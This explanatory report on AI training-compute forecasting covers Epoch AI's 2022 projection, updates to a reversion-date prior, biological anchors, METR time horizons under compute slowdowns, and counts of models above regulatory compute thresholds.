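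A large site is not necessarily one large training cluster. For example, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) shares its Colossus 2 site with Anthropic and the programming-tool maker Cursor. A developer can also split a training run between sites, though this is still uncommon.

The record for computing power at a single site is likely to stall for most of 2027. Epoch AI expects no data centre much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of the year. A Google site called Goodnight should reach 2.0 million H100 equivalents in October, only a third more than Colossus 2 has now. A site in Cedar Rapids should then raise the record to 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion should pass that in January 2028. Epoch AI calls this a "reversion to trend", by which it means a return to fast growth, not to the Moore's-law rate. A forecaster looking at the data in September 2027 could easily mistake the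 pause for a lasting slowdown.

Estimates for individual laboratories come closest to measuring what a developer could use for training:

| Developer | Compute in December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
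| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five companies, about a third as much as OpenAI, yet it had trained the largest known model. The record in 2025 evidently depended more on how companies chose to use their chips than on how many they had.

The growth rates are also less certain than the totals. Epoch AI estimates how many chips OpenAI has from the data-centre power the company disclosed, which implies that OpenAI's compute grew 4.5x in 2025. An alternative estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, gives nearly the same total for the end of 2025 but a higher one for the end of 2024, so it implies growth of only 3.2x. The estimate for Anthropic relies on an even weaker source, a memo in which its competitor OpenAI told investors how much power Anthropic had. Still, no plausible correction would bring either company's growth in 2025 below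 2.1x.

### Scoring the 2022 projection

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla projected that the largest training run in 2025 would use 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Whether they were right depends on what "2025" means:

| Date in 2025 | Largest known run (FLOP) | Compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Inside the interval, 0.6 times the median |
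| 1 March | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 times the upper end |
| 31 December | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 times the upper end |

January is probably the better reading. The simulation adds whole years to the level of compute in 2022, and the published median, with a reversion in 2031, implies a starting level of 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This fits early 2022, when the two largest models in Epoch AI's table had used 1.0 and 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On this reading, the projection was good. But the projection came out in March 2022, and counting three years from then puts the target date just after the release of Grok 3, which would make the projection too low.

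The projection for the year as a whole could still be right, but only if the compute estimates for three models were all too high. Grok 3's true compute would fall inside the interval if Epoch AI's estimate were three times too high. The estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 would also have to be too high, by factors of at least 1.5 and 3.6.

Neither verdict is much evidence about when the reversion happens. Under the paper's formula for slowing growth, with doubling times of 6 and 20 months, compute grows 43-fold from 2022 to 2025 if the reversion comes in 2026 and 63-fold if it comes in 2040. This difference is much smaller than the width of the interval. The 2025 result mainly tests the starting level and the fast growth rate, so it gives little reason to change the weights on the three scenarios.

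The projection for 2030 will be a better test. The lower end of its interval is 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The training compute record would be that low in 2030 only if it stayed at its July 2025 level for four and a half years. To reach the median of 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the start of 2030, it would have to grow 2.8x a year from Grok 4, which is well below the recent trend but still too fast to count as a reversion.

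## How to use a reversion-date prior

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla said that their 2022 work for Epoch AI offered projections, not predictions. They estimated how much compute the largest models would use if the trends of the past 70 years continued, with the slow trend eventually replacing the fast one. A prediction would also have to allow for whatever might break those trends.

A projection is enough for comparing assumptions, because a forecaster can change one input and see how far the result moves. It also provides a baseline for noticing that growth has sped up or slowed down. But deciding what odds to accept on a reversion by 2030, or how many staff a regulator will need that year, requires treating the 2022 distribution as a prior, as its authors suggested, then updating it on later evidence and adding the causes it leaves out.

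### Updating on survival

The simplest evidence for updating the prior is that the trend has lasted until some date. This example uses the same stand-in bell curves as before, centred 8, 12 and 18 years after the start of 2022, each with a standard deviation of two years. Conditioning on the trend's survival to that date means deleting the part of each curve before it, multiplying each scenario's weight by the fraction of its curve that remains, and rescaling the weights so that they add up to one.

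At the start of 2027, 93% of the bearish curve remains, along with almost all of the other two. The table gives the result for this and two later dates:

| Fast trend still going at the start of | Weights (bearish, middle, bullish) | Mean reversion date | Expected years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (the prior) | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | spring 2031 | 9.3 |
| 2027 | 0.74, 0.21, 0.05 | summer 2031 | 4.6 |
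| 2030 | 0.60, 0.32, 0.08 | early 2033 | 3.1 |
| 2032 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.15 | late 2034 | 2.8 |

If fast growth lasts until 2027, the mean reversion date moves only three months later, because the prior gave a 5% chance of an earlier reversion. Its lasting until 2032 would be much more informative. The middle scenario would become the most likely, and the expected time left before reversion would be almost as long as it had been in 2030. A forecaster who keeps postponing the date as the trend continues may therefore be updating correctly.

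The size of the update depends on the assumed width of the curves. With a standard deviation of three years instead of two, fast growth lasting to 2027 raises the mean from 9.3 years to 10.1, since wider curves put more probability on the years that have passed.

The date to condition on is the last one with good evidence of fast growth. This is currently September 2025, because developers have disclosed so little since. Conditioning on it moves the mean by one month. Someone who conditions on fast growth lasting until 2027, without knowing the size of the latest training runs, is assuming part of what the prior is meant to estimate.

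### Reweighting the scenarios

Evidence about the inputs, such as chip prices, can change the weights even if it doesn't directly measure training compute. Each scenario's new weight is its old weight times the probability of the evidence under that scenario, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1.

Suppose new data on chip prices are three times as likely under the middle scenario as under either of the others. Multiplying each scenario's weight by its relative likelihood gives 0.75, 0.60 and 0.05. Dividing these by their sum, 1.40, gives new weights of 0.54, 0.43 and 0.04. The mean moves from 9.3 to 10.1 years after the start of 2022, or early 2032. If the trend has also survived to 2027, the mean is 10.3 years.

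Choosing the likelihood ratio is the hard part. Epoch AI currently estimates that the cost of computation falls tenfold every 5.8 years, with a 90% interval of 4.5 to 7.5 years. Suppose we treated that interval as a bell curve for the yearly rate of decline and assumed that each scenario specifies an exact rate. The data would then be more than 100 times likelier under the middle scenario, where a tenfold fall takes 7 years, than under the bearish one, where it takes 12. The middle scenario would end up with 96% of the weight.

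That would be far too confident. The interval reflects measurement error in three years of prices, but the scenarios are about average rates over 8 to 18 years. A ratio of three uses the recent data as weak evidence about the longer period, which seems closer to what the data can support.

Even then, the evidence supports only the middle scenario's rate of price decline. The scenario's 12 years also include three years for specialised hardware, but Epoch AI's price series already contains most of that benefit. Allowing one year instead of three shortens the middle scenario to about 10.4 years and lowers the reweighted mean from 10.1 to 9.4.

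Reweighting the scenarios also can't account for uncertainty about the spending ceiling, because all three appear to assume the same one. Epoch AI's 2023 model for forecasting transformative AI (AI whose effects would compare with those of the industrial revolution) uses a range of ceilings instead. Its default 80% interval for spending on one training run is 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion given the model's figure of $117 trillion for world output.

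In each simulated path, spending follows its trend at first and then levels off. If trend spending is S and the ceiling is L, actual spending is L × (1 − e^(−S/L)). When S equals L, the developer spends 63% of the ceiling. The slowdown follows from the path of spending, so no one has to choose a reversion date in advance.

If the largest run costs $500 million in 2026 and that cost grows 3.65x a year, as assumed earlier, it would reach the bottom of the range of ceilings after 2.7 years and the top after 6.3.

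### Competing causes

Updating on evidence cannot correct for causes that the prior omits, because a scenario that starts with zero probability stays at zero. In all three scenarios, the trend ends because the cost of a run reaches a ceiling, so power shortages, government caps and the growing delays described in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* each need a separate distribution.

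These causes should not simply share the weight with the existing scenarios. Those scenarios are alternatives, whereas a power shortage and a spending ceiling can both lie ahead at once, and whichever comes first sets the reversion date. If the causes are independent, the trend survives to date T only if it survives each of them, so

P(reversion by T) = 1 − (1 − P₁(T)) × (1 − P₂(T)) × …

where P₁(T) is the probability that the first cause alone would have ended the trend by then, and so on.

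If the trend survives to the start of 2027, the illustrative spending distribution gives a 35% chance of a reversion before 2030. Suppose another cause has a 5% chance of ending the trend each year. The chance that it does so within three years is 14%, and the combined chance of a reversion before 2030 is 1 − 0.65 × 0.86, or 44%. Adding the two probabilities would give 49%, but that double-counts the cases where both causes would have acted. Including the second cause also moves the mean reversion date from the summer of 2031 to late 2030 and lowers the chance that the trend lasts until 2037 from 6.3% to 3.8%.

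Real causes are unlikely to be independent. If AI revenue disappointed investors, developers would have less to spend and chip makers would build fewer factories. The chance of a reversion before 2030 would be 35%, the same as from spending alone, if the two causes overlapped as much as possible, and 49% if they never coincided. A forecaster who doesn't know how the causes are related can use these figures as lower and upper limits.

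The formula also assumes that each cause either ends the fast trend or has no effect on it, but many limits only slow it. If one limit cut growth by 40%, from 5x a year to 3x, and a second cut the remaining rate by another 40%, training compute would grow only 1.8x a year. That is below the dividing line of 2.1x, so it would be a reversion, although neither limit would have caused it alone. For limits of this kind, it is better to combine their effects on growth before comparing the result with the dividing line.

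### The biological anchors

The 2022 prior was meant to improve one part of a forecast by Ajeya Cotra. In 2020 she estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, using "biological anchors", which are comparisons with computation in nature, such as in the human brain or in the brains of all animals throughout evolution. She then estimated when developers could afford that much compute, given trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms.

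Epoch AI replaced the spending and price estimates with its projection of training compute and calculated when the largest run would pass each of six anchors:

| Anchor | Median date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | August 2030 | January 2029 to May 2038 |
| Median (2.3 × 10³⁴ FLOP) | August 2046 | June 2039 to July 2060 |
| Highest | May 2072 | January 2057 to June 2089 |

These dates leave out algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers get the same performance from less compute. They also rely on the published compute figures, which after about 2030 are higher than the stated assumptions imply, as described earlier. The next table shows the date for the median anchor, recalculated by adding up growth year by year with doubling times of 6 and 20 months and the published slowdown formula.

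| Reversion date used in the formula | Largest run passes the median anchor |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 2059 |
| 2031 | late 2056 |
| 2034 | late 2049 |
| 2040 | late 2042 |

With a reversion in 2031, the crossing comes ten years later than the published date. Between the first two rows, delaying the reversion by one year brings the crossing forward by about 2.4 years, because a year of fast growth equals 3.3 years of slow growth. The reversion date therefore matters a great deal for any milestone well beyond it.

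Algorithmic progress matters even more. With a 2031 reversion, reducing the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.3 each year from 2022 would move the crossing from 2056 to 2043. A factor of 3 would move it to 2032, too soon after the reversion for slower growth to have much effect.

Those two factors come from the main reassessment of Cotra's forecast. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that she got spending and chip prices about right but assumed algorithmic progress of roughly 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Her estimate of algorithmic progress rested mainly on one study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She adjusted that rate downwards and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

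As a result, Alexander writes, effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grew 3.6x a year in Cotra's forecast and a later version by Tom Davidson, while the measured rate was 10.7x. Cotra's central date for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, was in the 2050s. When the analyst John Crox put the newer rates into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

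Alexander concludes that the framework was sound but one bad input threw off its forecast. He finds that the choice of anchors barely mattered, because using only the most plausible one, a human brain with tasks lasting hours to days, gives nearly the same answer. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replies that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

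Researchers can measure the rate of algorithmic progress, and the evidence on it favours Alexander. The anchors remain untested because nobody has yet built the system whose requirements they were meant to estimate. A date from the anchors is best read as an illustration of how the reversion prior feeds into a longer forecast.

*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* mentions a standard rule for merging two bell curves, which weights each mean by the inverse of its variance and produces a narrower curve. This rule suits independent measurements of one quantity. The anchors, like the three scenarios, are competing hypotheses, so a weighted average of their distributions suits them better.

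### From compute to the length of tasks

A more direct way to connect compute with capability is to use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked how slower compute growth would affect them.

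Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Ideas may get harder to find as the field advances, so keeping algorithms improving at a steady exponential rate requires ever more experimental compute. In the long run this gives

growth of the horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

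Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same, and r is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of experimental compute. Since the horizon and OpenAI's research compute (experiments and training) have both grown at roughly constant rates, the three authors conclude that γ is constant too. Halving the exponential growth rate of compute would then halve the horizon's.

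If the doubling time of research compute lengthened from six months to the 11-month dividing line, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about 13. At the Moore's-law rate, it would be 23 months. These conversions assume that research compute slows along with the largest training run. If a developer only moved chips from its final run to experiments, training compute would revert, but research compute, the model's input, would not slow.

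To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. On logarithmic scales, horizon plotted against compute was close to a straight line in each family, with similar slopes. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points, and 95% after adjusting for how well each model balanced size against data. The estimated slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a horizon 2.8 times longer.

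This is modest support, and the authors do not consider the result decisive. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and measured Llama's directly but less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattened somewhat among the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that compute keeps growing afterwards at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. An AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend.

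The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its increase happens after growth has slowed. The 80% figure may be more relevant to employers. METR (2026) warns that people can't delegate every task shorter than the 50% horizon, and that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays grow. When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker allowed γ to fall as compute rose, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability increased from two years to seven.

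### If AI speeds up its own research

The model assumes that compute is what limits research. This rules out what the authors call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. In an appendix, they add human researchers as a second input. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 1.6x a year, they find that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

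That appendix does not answer the objection, because AI systems might supply research labour much faster than a company can hire. The same equation implies that if the growth of research compute fell from 4x a year to 2x, research labour would have to grow about 6.7x a year to keep the horizon on its old path. A company could not expand its human staff that quickly for long, but it might be able to add AI agents at that rate. However, running the agents would use compute that the experiments they were designing would also need.

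In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin calls this one of the main unresolved disagreements about AI progress. He says that if Anthropic replaced all its staff with AI, its research might go only twice as fast because of limited compute, or it might go 10 or 20 times as fast. A twofold speedup would shorten the delays from a compute slowdown without eliminating them, while a speedup of 10 or 20 times might make them hardly matter.

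The seven-month doubling time is also an average over a period in which the horizon's growth sped up. Wiblin reports that the horizon has doubled every four months since mid-2024. If growth in the horizon were strictly proportional to growth in compute, research compute growth would also have had to speed up, for example from 4x a year to about 11x. OpenAI's research spending seems to have risen by only about 60% in 2025, so something else probably contributed to the speedup.

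*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that developers rapidly increased reinforcement learning compute until it caught up with pretraining compute. This catch-up can happen only once, and the post estimates that it moves the long-term trend forward by less than a year. If so, the seven-month doubling is still a reasonable basis for forecasts into the 2030s. If the faster pace lasts, the model starts from the wrong rate and its milestone dates are too late, whatever happens to compute.

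### Counting models above a legal threshold

Some governments use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that the EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and a US executive order set one at 10²⁶. How many models cross a fixed threshold depends partly on how long training compute keeps growing fast.

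*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the total compute available for AI, assigns a share to training, and divides that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. It forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148).

Their growth rate was a compromise between 6.3x a year, from past training compute, and 3.4x, from a separate forecast. They also tried other compromises:

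| Growth of total AI compute per year | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by end of 2028 | Above 10²⁷ | Above 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7x | 64 | 15 | 0 |
| 4.1x (main estimate) | 81 | 27 | 3 |
| 4.4x | 87 | 30 | 4 |
| 4.9x | 101 | 41 | 8 |

The growth rates are calculated from the weights Kumar and Manning used, and the counts are their medians. Raising growth from 3.7x to 4.9x increases the count above 10²⁶ by about 60% but nearly triples the count above 10²⁷, so continued growth at the frontier matters more for higher thresholds.

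None of these cases includes a reversion. The closest is the conservative scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), in which investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion. That scenario still has 61 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. The median scenario, where the largest cluster costs $200 billion, has 235, and the aggressive one, where it costs $1 trillion, has 528. Even after the largest developers stop scaling up, others keep passing 10²⁶ FLOP years after the leaders did.

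Those scenarios differ not only in investment but also in how many models developers release and how many come close to the largest. Epoch AI found that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP was less sensitive to investment than to the total number of models or how compute was spread among them. Someone forecasting a regulator's workload should therefore not put all their effort into estimating the reversion date.

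Kumar and Manning's median forecast was seven models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2025, with an interval of 3 to 11. Three were known by that September, at the low end of the interval.

A threshold can also rise with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 models a year would come within a factor of ten of that run, a number that stays roughly constant through 2028. The estimate depends on compute remaining about as concentrated as they project. After a reversion, smaller developers could catch up, and the number would probably rise.

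Raising the threshold at a fixed rate would carry a different risk. Suppose a regulator set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run's compute and raised it 4x a year to match the fast trend. If training compute then grew only 2.1x a year, the threshold would overtake the largest run in about three and a half years, and the rule would cover no new models. Tying the threshold to the largest measured run avoids that problem if developers disclose their compute.

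The EU has been slow to decide whether to change its threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold and that the European Commission would brief governments on its plans in September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold within months.

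### Errors to avoid

Forecasters can easily count the same progress twice when moving from compute to capability. The 2022 projection extends a trend that already reflects both larger budgets and cheaper chips. Multiplying its results by 1.37x a year for better price-performance would inflate them 23-fold after ten years. The projection leaves out algorithmic progress, so a forecast of capability has to add it once.

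Time horizons are different because they already reflect better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from their data that algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. Moving their delayed date for one-month tasks earlier to allow for this progress would count the progress twice.

Forecasters also tend to read an upper bound as if it were a central estimate. Epoch AI avoids this in its model of transformative AI. It starts from the compute a model would need to write scientific papers that experts could not tell from human work. Developers might find a method that needs less compute, so Epoch treats this figure as a soft upper bound and reduces its distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by two sevenths. A requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰. The size of the reduction is a judgment, but making none would mean assuming that developers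 never find such a method. The date when training costs reach the spending ceiling is also an upper bound. It belongs in the formula for competing causes as the latest date at which spending limits would end the trend.

A slowdown in compute growth would not stop AI from improving. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, the time horizon doubles every 23 months when compute grows at the Moore's-law rate. At that pace, it would still grow about 35-fold in a decade. Under their equation for algorithms, progress would continue even if research compute stopped growing altogether, but each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last.
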